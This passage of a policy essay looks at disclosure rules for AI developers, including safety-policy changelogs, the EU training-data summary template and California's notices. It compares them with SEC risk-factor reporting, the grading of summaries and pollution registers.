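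The document that Anthropic uses to meet its legal duties has a less complete public history than the company's voluntary policies. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* page links to every version up to May 2026, and the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* links to an archive of previous goals.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the laws require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. The invented developer could do this in one line: "Limit for release without extra biological safeguards raised from 15 to 20 percentage points (weaker)."

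Zhu argues that a redline, a copy of the document with every insertion and deletion marked, would meet this duty. Anthropic publishes redlines for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced the next revision, version 3.1, in full and found five material changes, all of which were marked in the redline. Anthropic's summary listed two "minor updates" and some smaller edits for style and clarity. On the strict reading, the summary and the changelog inside the policy together did not disclose two of the five changes.

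But a redline alone doesn't fully meet Zhu's own standard, because it does not label changes as stronger or weaker. Readers can also miss changes marked in a redline, just as investors often miss changed wording in annual reports. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, a higher tier of safeguards. Obsolete later clarified that the redline discussed the change, although the web page linking to the redline did not highlight it. A short list of changes alongside the redline would have made this one easier to find.

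Companies and critics would still disagree about how to label some changes. Anthropic's old promise to pause, for example, had an exception that let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund conclude that the promise was always conditional in principle, so Anthropic could argue that version 3.0 weakened it less than it seemed. A duty to list changes should also require companies to keep old versions public, so that readers can compare the texts and judge for themselves.

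A developer could also hide a serious change among dozens of trivial ones. Zhu warns that this can happen with redlines, and a list of 86 items would have the same problem unless the company put the most important changes first.

The AI Office already receives every update from signatories, so even without a new law its staff could compare the versions and ask about changes that a changelog leaves out. That would help officials but not the public. New York's new office could probably require developers to publish a list of changes, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to require one.

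## The EU's mandatory template for training-data summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, including free and open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Providers must use a standard form for the summary, which an author might use to judge whether a company is likely to have copied her books. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a standard form for safety reports, and training-data summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk. But frontier developers have to fill in the form too, so it is an early test of what a fixed format achieves.

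The European Commission released the form in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Unlike the code of practice, the template is mandatory, according to the Commission's FAQ.

### What the form asks for

The template starts with fields for the summary's version and links to any earlier versions, so readers would not have to search for old texts as Zhu had to for safety frameworks. It then covers the model, the sources of its training data and how the company processed the data.

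The questions about public sources are the most precise. A developer must name and link to every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) from public text datasets, it would have to name every text dataset of more than 300 billion tokens. Developers that collect web pages themselves must name their crawlers (the programs that do the collecting) and state when the crawlers ran and whether they respected paywalls and similar barriers. They must also list the top 10% of the website domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

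The form requires much less information about private sources. A developer with licensed data only has to say so and tick whether it is text, images, audio or video. The European Commission reasons that the owners already know about the deals they signed. Developers name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge. They also describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material.

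The Commission presents these differences as a compromise with trade secrecy. For the same reason, developers don't have to disclose the mix of their sources, and they give the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. The largest amount in the middle range is 10,000 times the smallest, and frontier models probably all fall in the top range. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed a blueprint for the template, wanted exact figures. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the broad ranges as a dilution of that blueprint.

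Even the precise questions leave room for interpretation. Two weeks after the template appeared, *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies could not tell whether the 10% rule applied to each type of content or to all content combined, or how to measure the amount of content.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical Model K scraped 900 text websites and 100 video websites, and every video site supplied more gigabytes than any text site. If the developer ranks all the sites together by gigabytes, the top 10% consists of the 100 video sites. If it takes the top 10% of each type, it lists 90 text sites and 10 video sites. Only 10 sites appear on both lists, and a newspaper's site could appear only on the second. The template asks for a list that is "representative" across types of content, which favours the second method,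 but it gives no formula.

### Few summaries before enforcement

The duty took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but few developers met it in the months that followed. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft without the official title. It found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that the leading developers had still published nothing to assess.

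Some companies had instead written a paragraph about training data in a model card. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes a sentence from the Gemini 3 Pro model card that many other companies could also publish. It refers to data that Google acquires or generates in its business and to "AI-generated synthetic data".

Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were working to understand the requirements, and that Mistral didn't reply. The confusion over domains gives the companies' explanation some support. But the template was already six months old, and SpeakLeash, an open collaboration that builds a Polish model, had completed it.

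The number of published summaries rose as the AI Office gained the power to issue fines. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, published on 7 August 2026. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80.

The threat of fines may explain the increase, though companies had also released more models and the researchers had spent longer searching. Some of the newer summaries cover old models, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, whose deadline is not until August 2027. In August the lab found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

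The list of missing summaries also grew, from about 20 models to 46. These counts are preliminary and depend on how the lab interprets the law. For example, the lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna without changing it much, one summary might be enough for both.

The AI Office followed up on missing summaries in its August requests and wrote to companies that had ignored informal questions about copyright, as Euractiv reported. The office has also opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler. Under the Commission's notice, the office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the company used any particular book or article.

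### What the grades measure

Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 questions, such as whether a summary gives the provider's name and whether its links lead to the right place. An evaluator answers each question with 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient). Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Methodology* (2026) gives each question a weight from 1 to 25 according to its importance. The score is

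score = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the answer to question i and wᵢ is its weight. Questions that don't apply to a model drop out. If only two questions applied, with weights of 25 and 1, a summary that answered only the more important one would score 96%, and a summary that answered only the other would score 4%.

Each summary gets two grades. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade covers whether readers can find the document, open it and understand it well enough to act on it. A D+ starts at 40%, a C at 50% and a C+ at 60%.

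The 38 summaries that the lab had graded by August mostly received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The December list is similar. Of its 64 graded summaries, 46 have a C or C+ for transparency and 27 have a D+ or worse for usefulness. The grades barely vary within a company:

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
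| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

Companies that wrote their answers once and reused most of them would probably produce this pattern. But it is only weak evidence of reuse, because each grade covers a range of scores and two quite different texts could both receive a C.

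A high grade doesn't necessarily mean a company disclosed much. Bria AI, which trains its image model only on licensed data, scored 95% for usefulness in the January assessment, but the template asks for very little about licensed data. The researchers also assume that answers are correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so an invented list of websites could earn full marks.

The method can also be too harsh. The researchers count optional fields as if they were mandatory to reward companies that volunteer information. As a result, a company that provides everything the law requires can still lose points. In the January assessment, the second evaluator checked the first one's scores instead of grading separately. The two recorded no disagreements, but a checker who has seen the first score is more likely to accept it. For both reasons, the specific omissions are stronger evidence than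 the grades.

Useful summaries matter to buyers as well as authors. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Germany's federal printing company, compares 39 models for use in public offices and includes provider transparency among its criteria. Dalerci and colleagues write that, in their experience, these offices often choose a model because of media coverage or the country it comes from. A good summary could give the offices a better reason, but only if they can find and understand it.

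### Required fields that companies left vague

By August, no provider had listed the websites it crawled. This is probably the most useful field for a publisher, and the Commission had already weighed trade secrecy when it decided to require it, so companies can't easily use secrecy as an excuse. The other gaps that the AI Accountability Lab found range from missing facts to awkward filing:

| Subject | What the template or notice requires | What the lab found |
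|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset | Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version |
| Crawlers | Their names | Some companies, including Mistral, gave none |
| Illegal content | General description of measures | Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method; xAI did not mention child sexual abuse material |
| Models covered | A shared summary only if the contents would be identical | Google used one document for a whole family of models |
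| Publication | Clearly visible on the company's website, and alongside the model | OpenAI's summary was on a general help page about the AI Act |

An answer can be useless to publishers and website owners if it omits the version of Common Crawl or the name of the crawler a company used. Common Crawl's operator updates the archive periodically, so a publisher that knew the version could look up which of its own pages that version contained. A website owner who knows a crawler's name can block it. Without these details, they learn only that the company trained its model on web pages, which was already obvious.

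Microsoft's "may use" is a good example of boilerplate because the statement is true whether or not the company filtered the data for this model. The template asks for the latest date on which the company collected any data, but Anthropic gave a date up to which "some data was collected". In the earlier document for its Phi-4 model, Microsoft answered a question about training on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues considered this answer neither relevant nor clear.

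The lab also found better practice. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed important differences, including when each model went on sale. The best summaries came from smaller developers. The researchers recommend the summary for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models as an example for others, though they found faults in it. When they met the Apertus team, the team agreed with their criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

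Small developers may find it easier to be open because they have fewer products and face fewer lawsuits. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about the sites the company had scraped. A list that included Reddit could have helped Reddit's case. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) gives copyright litigation as one reason companies are reluctant to describe their data.

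The template is also part of the problem because it asks for many answers in narrative form, which the Commission chose to keep the summaries simple. Blankvoort and colleagues found that companies filled in the same fields so differently that the summaries were hard to assess consistently. The researchers would have preferred more guidance on what each answer should look like.

### California's notices

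California has a similar law without a template. Its Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 categories of information, including how the developer acquired the data, whether it contains copyrighted or private material, and how the developer cleaned it.

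OpenAI's notice lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. According to Orr, copyright holders can't tell from it whether OpenAI used their work, and no one can tell whether the data includes private information. The European summaries have much the same weakness, but the EU form has a field for the names of crawled websites, so anyone can see when a company hasn't supplied them. Critics have a harder time showing that OpenAI left out something specific, because a "high-level summary" could mean almost anything.

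xAI considers even this law too intrusive. It sued, arguing that the law forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

Researchers could measure the effect of the EU template by using the same questions to compare a company's European summary with its Californian notice for the same model. Because the company and the data would be the same, any difference in detail would be easier to attribute to the rules.

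More detail might still not satisfy every reader. Orr argues that readers can know what is in a dataset without knowing why a company chose it, how its crawlers selected pages, or how anyone could contest those choices. This is a serious problem for researchers studying bias, but less so for a newspaper that only wants to know whether a company copied its articles. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), whose authors include several Stanford researchers, compares data transparency rules to nutrition labels and finds that the rules make too little use of research on which disclosures work.

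### What a form could do for safety reports

The template gave the summaries common headings and made omissions easy to spot. Enforcement probably did more than the template to get companies to publish at all, since the largest developers had ignored the template for months. Neither has yet made the summaries very detailed, even in fields for plain facts that a company should have in its records.

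Safety reports might benefit more from a template than training-data summaries do, because companies have somewhat different reasons to be vague in them. A list of scraped websites could help thousands of copyright owners sue, while few people could sue over a biology test score. The Model Report is also confidential, so companies have less reason to leave out trade secrets. California's transparency reports are closer to the training-data summaries, because they are public and precise figures carry a legal risk.

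On a form for safety tests, companies would have to give details such as how they ran and scored each test, which are harder to supply than the name of a crawler. A blank field would be as obvious as a missing list of websites, but a completed form would not make different tests comparable.

If New York's new office writes such a form, it will also need to say how to calculate each figure. The Commission did this for large datasets with its 3% rule, but it left companies to work out what "top 10%" meant for crawled websites.

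## Risk factors in US company annual reports

The EU's training-data template is little more than a year old, so it is too early to know how the summaries will change as companies get used to writing them. US companies have written about their risks for much longer. A risk factor is a passage in which a company warns investors of something that could hurt its business, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a supplier. Many companies published risk factors voluntarily in the 1990s. Since December 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has required most listed companies to include them in their annual reports.

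Risk factor sections are the closest precedent for SB 53 among financial disclosures. A voluntary practice became compulsory, and the regulator named the subject without prescribing any measurements, so each company chose its own words. Researchers who have since compared tens of thousands of annual reports found that the text grew longer and vaguer, but that it also contained information investors could have used.

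### Why companies list every risk

Since 2005, the SEC has required companies to discuss "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky" in their annual reports. Before then, it required this only when a company offered shares or bonds to the public. Chiu (2017) notes that the smallest companies are exempt, that the others must report material changes every quarter, and that the SEC gives only broad guidance on content. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) explain in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* that critics objected from the start that a company doesn't have to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it would cost. SB 53 doesn't require either estimate for catastrophic risks.

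The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave companies another reason to publish risk factors. Shareholders often sue when a company's forecast turns out to be wrong. The act provides a legal protection, called a safe harbor, to a company that labels its forecast as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could cause a different result.

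Suppose a furniture maker forecasts 10% sales growth and warns that it depends on one timber supplier. If sales fall because the supplier goes bankrupt, shareholders who sue over the forecast will probably lose. The company will find it harder to rely on its warning if sales fall because of a warehouse fire instead.

Its lawyers will therefore want to mention fires too. Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that leads to a $20 million lawsuit, and that a warning would prevent the lawsuit. The warning is then worth

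0.001 × $20,000,000 = $20,000 a year.

If the paragraph costs $400 to write, it would be worth it for the company to include it even if the fire were 50 times less likely. Repeating it next year costs almost nothing. The extra work falls on readers, not the company, because they have one more paragraph to get through before they reach the one about the timber supplier.

Harvard Magazine (2019) reported that investors can also sue over foreseeable problems a company left out, which gives companies a reason to include even tiny details. Deleting an old warning is riskier than keeping it, and Campbell and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies very rarely remove a risk once they have disclosed it. They also quote gunmaker Remington Arms's 2009 report, which warned that "weather and other Acts of God" could destroy its stock.

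The word "meaningful" is supposed to discourage generic warnings, since a warning that could apply to any company may not protect the one that uses it. Vague risk factors can also become evidence against a company. Shareholders sued Credit Suisse for allegedly concealing how much it had invested in mortgage-backed securities, and their complaint drew heavily on an SEC letter that criticized the bank's annual report, including its risk factors. The bank paid $70 million to settle in 2011. A cautious company therefore has reason to describe the risks it knows best in detail and add general warnings about the rest.

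SB 53 does not similarly reward developers for listing risks. Its rule against false statements may make them reluctant to publish figures, but it gives them little reason to describe every conceivable accident. Transparency reports could therefore become as vague as risk factors, though developers would not face the same pressure to make them longer.

### Longer and vaguer

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) is the most thorough study of the text itself. It covers 75,991 annual reports (officially called Form 10-K) that 10,452 companies filed for the years 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The amount of boilerplate and carry-over roughly tripled, growing faster than the reports themselves, and specificity fell.

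The researchers used a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "actuarial" and "pension". It sorted the text into 150 topics, which the researchers named. Three topics accounted for virtually all the extra length: the valuation of assets at market prices ("fair value"), companies' internal financial controls, and risk factors. The growth in each followed a new rule. The median amount of text on risk factors rose gradually until 2004, jumped in 2005 when the SEC's rule took effect, and kept rising. By 2013 it had grown by almost 2,300 words.

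Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The trends remained when Dyer and colleagues controlled for companies' size, debt, losses and complexity, and when they followed the same companies over time. They also applied their program to 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which the SEC's rule didn't cover, and found almost no risk-factor text before or after 2005.

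The table compares passages on risk factors and internal controls with the parts of the report that companies don't write mainly to comply with a specific disclosure or accounting rule. All figures are medians.

| Measure | Risk factors | Internal controls | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over: words in sentences that share an eight-word phrase with the company's previous report | 86% | 90% | 65% |
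| Boilerplate: words in sentences with a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year | 29% | 87% | 23% |
| Redundancy: words in sentences that appear elsewhere in the same report | 0.6% | 13% | 5% |
| Specificity: names, places, dates and amounts per 1,000 words | 14 | 26 | 54 |
| Informative numbers per 1,000 words | 1.3 | 4.3 | 18.9 |

By these measures, the main weakness of risk factors is a lack of specificity, rather than copying from other companies. They are only a quarter as specific as other topics, and a 5,000-word section would contain about six informative numbers. They contain only slightly more boilerplate than other topics and hardly any redundancy. The boilerplate measure may be too lenient, though, because it detects only shared phrases and would miss two companies making the same empty point in different words.

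The carry-over measure has the opposite problem, because it can count updated sentences as carried over. The invented sentences about the Marlow Test would count as 100% carry-over despite their new scores, because each contains an unchanged eight-word phrase. The 86% for risk factors could therefore include some useful updates, although text with so few numbers can't contain many of this kind.

Disclosures about internal controls are almost entirely boilerplate, but this may not matter much. The rules largely dictate the wording, and readers mainly need to know whether the auditor found the controls effective. Standard wording also makes an unusual sentence easy to spot. But risk factors are supposed to explain what is different about a company, so general wording defeats their purpose.

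Dyer and colleagues also ranked companies by how much their share prices fluctuated, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The riskiest companies had already written a lot about risk before 2005 and added relatively little afterwards. The safest companies, which had to fill the section even if they had few serious risks, added a great deal, and their text contained more boilerplate, more carry-over and fewer numbers.

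The rules on fair value worked better in this respect. Companies with the most intangible assets, such as brands and patents, added more than twice as much text as those with the fewest, and the two groups' text didn't differ consistently in quality. Dyer and colleagues suggest that companies used their freedom to leave out what wasn't material. A rule can therefore produce long reports without making companies it barely affects write as much as the others.

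Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that none of this measures whether the text was useful to investors. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advises caution in drawing strong conclusions from any one of their findings because they took such a broad view.

### What investors learned

Campbell and colleagues tested whether investors could learn from risk factors which companies were risky. They studied 9,076 annual reports from 2005 to 2008, the first years of the rule. The average risk section had 4,902 words, about 11% of the report. The researchers counted how often each section used words from a list of more than 300 connected with risk, which they sorted into financial, legal, tax and other kinds of risk.

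Companies that already looked riskier wrote more, and they focused on the kinds of risk they faced. For example, companies with more debt gave more of their section to financial risk. When debt was higher by 10% of a company's assets, the share of financial terms among its risk words was about 1.5 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 13%.

The researchers then asked whether the sections contained anything investors didn't already know. They controlled for each company's earlier risk and looked at what happened after the report came out. The table shows the estimated difference between companies at the 75th and 25th percentiles for the amount of risk disclosure.

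| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Beta, how strongly the share price moves with the whole market, over the next year | 2.5% higher |
| Volatility of the share price apart from market movements, over the next year | 1.9% higher |
| Gap between buyers' and sellers' prices (the bid-ask spread), over the next year | 2.7% lower |
| Return in the three days around publication, compared with similar shares | 0.68 percentage points lower |

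A narrower gap between buyers' and sellers' prices suggests that some investors had less of an information advantage over others. The effects are small. A company with a beta of 1 would have had a beta of about 1.025. The yearly figures also can't show that investors learned about the risks from the report, since investors could have heard the same news elsewhere that year. The three-day return is better evidence because it leaves less time for other news.

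Campbell and colleagues conclude that risk factors are not boilerplate on average, which is compatible with what Dyer and colleagues found. A company that writes ten vague paragraphs about its debts gives investors a hint that a company that writes only one does not, even if neither gives a figure. But the hint comes from the length, so it would disappear if every company wrote ten paragraphs.

In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) studied what the companies wrote rather than how much. They used a program to measure specificity the same way Dyer and colleagues did. Their example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", contains two names in nine words. A vaguer version that mentions only a region and a supplier contains none. Accounting students scored a sample of reports by hand, and their scores largely matched the program's.

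When risk factors were more specific, share prices moved more, up or down, in the three days around publication, and there was more trading. The text itself probably mattered, because Hope and colleagues found that a company's specificity score from its 2006 report didn't predict the reaction to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the rule. If these companies' shares always moved more when they reported, the score should have predicted those earlier reactions too.

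They also used valuations from the bank Morgan Stanley, which since 2007 has required its analysts to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company as well as a main one. A wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic valuations should mean that the share price could end up far from the main one, but this was true only for companies with more specific risk factors. Analysts apparently needed the details to judge how uncertain a company's future was.

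Companies were less specific when competitors could benefit from the details, and Hope and colleagues found the stronger market reaction only among companies that had less to lose from competitors learning them. This is a bad sign for AI safety reports, because frontier developers compete closely and a detailed account of a safeguard or a test can help a rival as well as a regulator.

### The changes investors missed

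Investors can miss useful information even when it is available to them. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared the reports that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier reports. They then calculated the return from buying shares in companies that had changed their text little and betting against those that had changed it a lot.

The strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard measures of risk would predict. When the researchers used only changes in the risk factors, it earned 1.88 points a month more, or over 22% a year. That is the highest of many results in the study and probably overstates what an investor could expect. However, changes in the text also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies.

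Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, but adjusted over the following months as the bad news reached investors in other ways. About 86% of the changes to the reports' wording made them more negative. The other 14% predicted share price gains.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with Baxter International, a maker of medical products. In its report for 2008, Baxter wrote that its Colleague pumps, which deliver food and drugs to patients, might lead to "additional charges". The next report, published on 23 February 2010, changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". It also mentioned the pumps almost three times as often and the word "recall" 50% more. The share price didn't react. In late April and early May, *The New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps and that Baxter was recalling its own.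 The shares lost more than 20% in about two weeks.

Anyone who had compared the two reports would have had two months' warning, but few people seem to make such comparisons. Cohen and colleagues cite research showing that investors downloaded the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after it came out, though some would have read it elsewhere. They also point out that financial tables put last year's figures next to this year's. Readers can see at once that sales have fallen, but they have to find last year's report to see that a company has added the word "substantial".

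Carry-over can help readers notice important changes. Baxter's new wording was informative because the company had left so much of its text unchanged in earlier years. If a company rewrote its whole section every year, readers couldn't tell an important change from a rewording.

Investors seem to notice changes that companies report separately. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* examines the updates that companies must publish when their risks change materially between annual reports. Companies that published an update had significantly lower returns around the date of the report than other companies. An update is harder to miss than a small wording change in a 5,000-word section, which supports Zhu's case for making AI developers list each change to their safety frameworks. Developers could do the same for test results by printing the previous model's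 score beside the new one.

### Companies that improved

Most of these studies look at one period or follow a trend, but *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) compares risk factor disclosures before and after they became compulsory. The carrot in the title is the safe harbor, which rewarded companies for publishing risk factors, and the stick is the SEC rule that required them to.

When disclosure was voluntary, companies that faced a greater risk of lawsuits listed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year and used more readable language. Their risk factors also gave investors more information about how risky the company was than those of companies with a low risk of lawsuits. After disclosure became mandatory, Nelson and Pritchard no longer found a significant difference in how informative the two groups' risk factors were.

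The gap closed because the companies with a low risk of lawsuits improved, not because the better group got worse, according to *Carrot or Stick?*. The paper concludes that, for some companies, a voluntary system was no substitute for a rule.

This seems to contradict Dyer and colleagues, who found that low-risk companies responded with boilerplate, but the two studies define low risk differently, one by the threat of lawsuits and the other by share price movements. They also make different comparisons, and a company that had published almost nothing before 2005 could improve a lot and still write a vaguer section than a riskier company. Both results suggest that the rule mainly affected companies that had previously disclosed little.

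The rule may also have had a useful side effect. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compared companies that had disclosed risks voluntarily with those that waited until they had to (HKUST, 2022). The second group published more forecasts after 2005. Since these companies now had to write warnings anyway, their managers saw less risk of a lawsuit if a forecast proved wrong.

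SB 53 might also have the most effect on the companies that had disclosed least. Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing long system cards, while xAI had released Grok 4 without one. Unlike the low-risk companies that filled their new sections with boilerplate, xAI and Meta build some of the most capable models in the world, so they have real risks to describe and could not blame vague reports on a lack of material.

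### The SEC's repairs

The SEC first tried to improve risk factors by writing to companies. In 2010 it warned them to avoid generic risks that could apply to any company. Hope and colleagues describe a letter to Eagle Materials, a building materials company that had said economic conditions could affect its pension fund. An SEC official called this "too broad and generic" and asked why the risk would be unique to the company.

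The SEC publishes its letters to companies and their replies after it finishes a review, so other companies can learn what it considers too vague. AI developers have no similar way to learn what the AI Office considers too vague, because its talks with their rivals are private.

In August 2020 the SEC changed the rule to require companies to discuss "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, and to group them under headings. If the section is longer than 15 pages, companies must add a summary of no more than two pages. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and those that still do must put them at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors".

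The 15-page limit is generous, allowing about 7,500 words at 500 words a page. In the reports that Campbell and colleagues studied, a quarter of companies wrote more than about 6,600 words and a tenth more than about 9,400, so between a tenth and a quarter would have needed a summary. The share is probably larger now if sections have continued to grow.

These changes help readers find the important parts and skip the rest, but they do much less to change what companies write. A furniture maker that moves its warning about fires to the back of the section still has the same legal reasons to include it. It can also avoid moving a generic risk to the back by adding a few words about its own business. The summary may also become boilerplate, since the company chooses what goes into it.

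Removing a requirement can have a clearer effect. Text on internal controls peaked at about 3,900 words in the median report for 2006, then fell to about 2,100 after new auditing rules let auditors combine two reports into one.

The SEC is now considering broader cuts. It put a revision of its disclosure rules on its agenda in 2025, and in January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on how to focus them on material information. Shorter requirements would probably reduce text that companies write only because a rule requires it. Risk factors would be harder to shorten, because many companies published them before they had to. Legal protection for leaving out risks that every company faces would address the cause of their length more directly.

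### Writing for machines

Many of the first readers of an annual report are now computer programs, which investment funds use to download the report and score its tone, often by counting negative words. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, studied whether companies adjust their language in response.

"How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening" used download patterns to estimate how many of each company's readers were machines. In 2011, the researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial reports, and programs soon began to use it. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on these words more than other companies did. They didn't cut back in the same way on negative words that appeared only in older dictionaries meant for human readers. If these companies had just had better news to report,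 they would probably have used fewer negative words of both kinds.

Cao and colleagues later found supporting evidence from 2018, when investors could begin using the language model BERT to measure tone in a more sophisticated way. The effect was stronger among companies that needed to raise money and those with a lower risk of lawsuits. Companies also made their reports easier for programs to process, which helps everyone who analyses them.

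AI developers could do the same, since anyone can ask a language model to grade a system card. If graders count negative words, a developer can replace "the model failed the test" with "the model did not reach the required score", which would improve the grade without giving readers more information about the model.

It is harder to manipulate a measure that requires a particular fact, such as the score on a named test and the number of attempts. A developer would have to omit the fact, which a program can easily detect, or break the law by inventing it.

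### Investors, auditors and the number of companies

Safety reports lack the audience of investors that risk factors have. Investors can make money by reading an annual report more carefully than others do, as the Baxter case shows, and they can punish a company for bad news by selling its shares. Researchers can also use share prices to measure whether the text was informative. No market prices the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon. If a developer has publicly traded shares, their price mostly reflects expected profits, and people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

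Annual reports also include audited financial statements. Auditors don't verify every risk factor, but if a company plays down its dependence on a customer who then fails to pay, the loss will appear in later accounts. Safety reports have no equivalent to these accounts, and even the Illinois audits will mainly check whether developers follow their own rules.

Some of the thousands of companies that file annual reports lose a lawsuit or go bankrupt every month, so researchers can also test whether changes in the text predicted these events. Catastrophes are rare, so an AI developer could publish misleading reassurances for years without an accident exposing them, and a year without an accident wouldn't show that an alarming report was wrong.

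Some of the accounting methods can't be used on frontier safety reports because there are too few developers. Dyer and colleagues had thousands of companies in each year, so they could define boilerplate as a phrase that 75% of companies share. With five developers, the same test would depend on whether a fourth developer happened to use the phrase. But the small number would also let a few officials read every report in full and compare it with the developer's previous one, which a regulator can't do for the risk disclosures of thousands of listed companies.

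## Pollution registers, impact statements and climate reports

Companies write risk factors for investors, mostly in prose. Environmental law requires three other kinds of report, with very different results. The Toxics Release Inventory, a US pollution register, consists almost entirely of numbers. Environmental impact statements predict a project's environmental effects before the government approves it, and often run to hundreds of pages. Climate reports began as general prose and gradually added figures, though the EU is now dropping many of the figures it recently began to require.

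### A register in pounds

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, a plant that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how many pounds it released into the air, water and land, and how many it shipped elsewhere as waste. The EPA publishes the figures in a database, which was the first national record of toxic emissions.

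The form asks for a specific number, which leaves almost no room for boilerplate. A plant that released 12,000 pounds of toluene enters 12,000 in a box, and although the figure may be wrong, anyone can compare it with last year's or with another plant's.

The first figures, for 1987, came out in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined whether journalists and investors learned anything new from them. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it. Companies in the inventory also lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out, so investors had apparently expected less pollution or less publicity. Some of the emissions were almost two and a half years old by then, but late data can still be news if nobody has published anything like it before.

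Journalists remained important readers. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that a plant's emissions got more coverage if more newspapers operated nearby. In Campa's model, companies cut emissions because they fear losing customers after such coverage. The economist Nicholas Sanders found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory gave them more information, although earlier research had found no effect on their behaviour. Few of these readers needed expertise, since a reporter could sort the plants by pounds emitted and write about the largest emitter.

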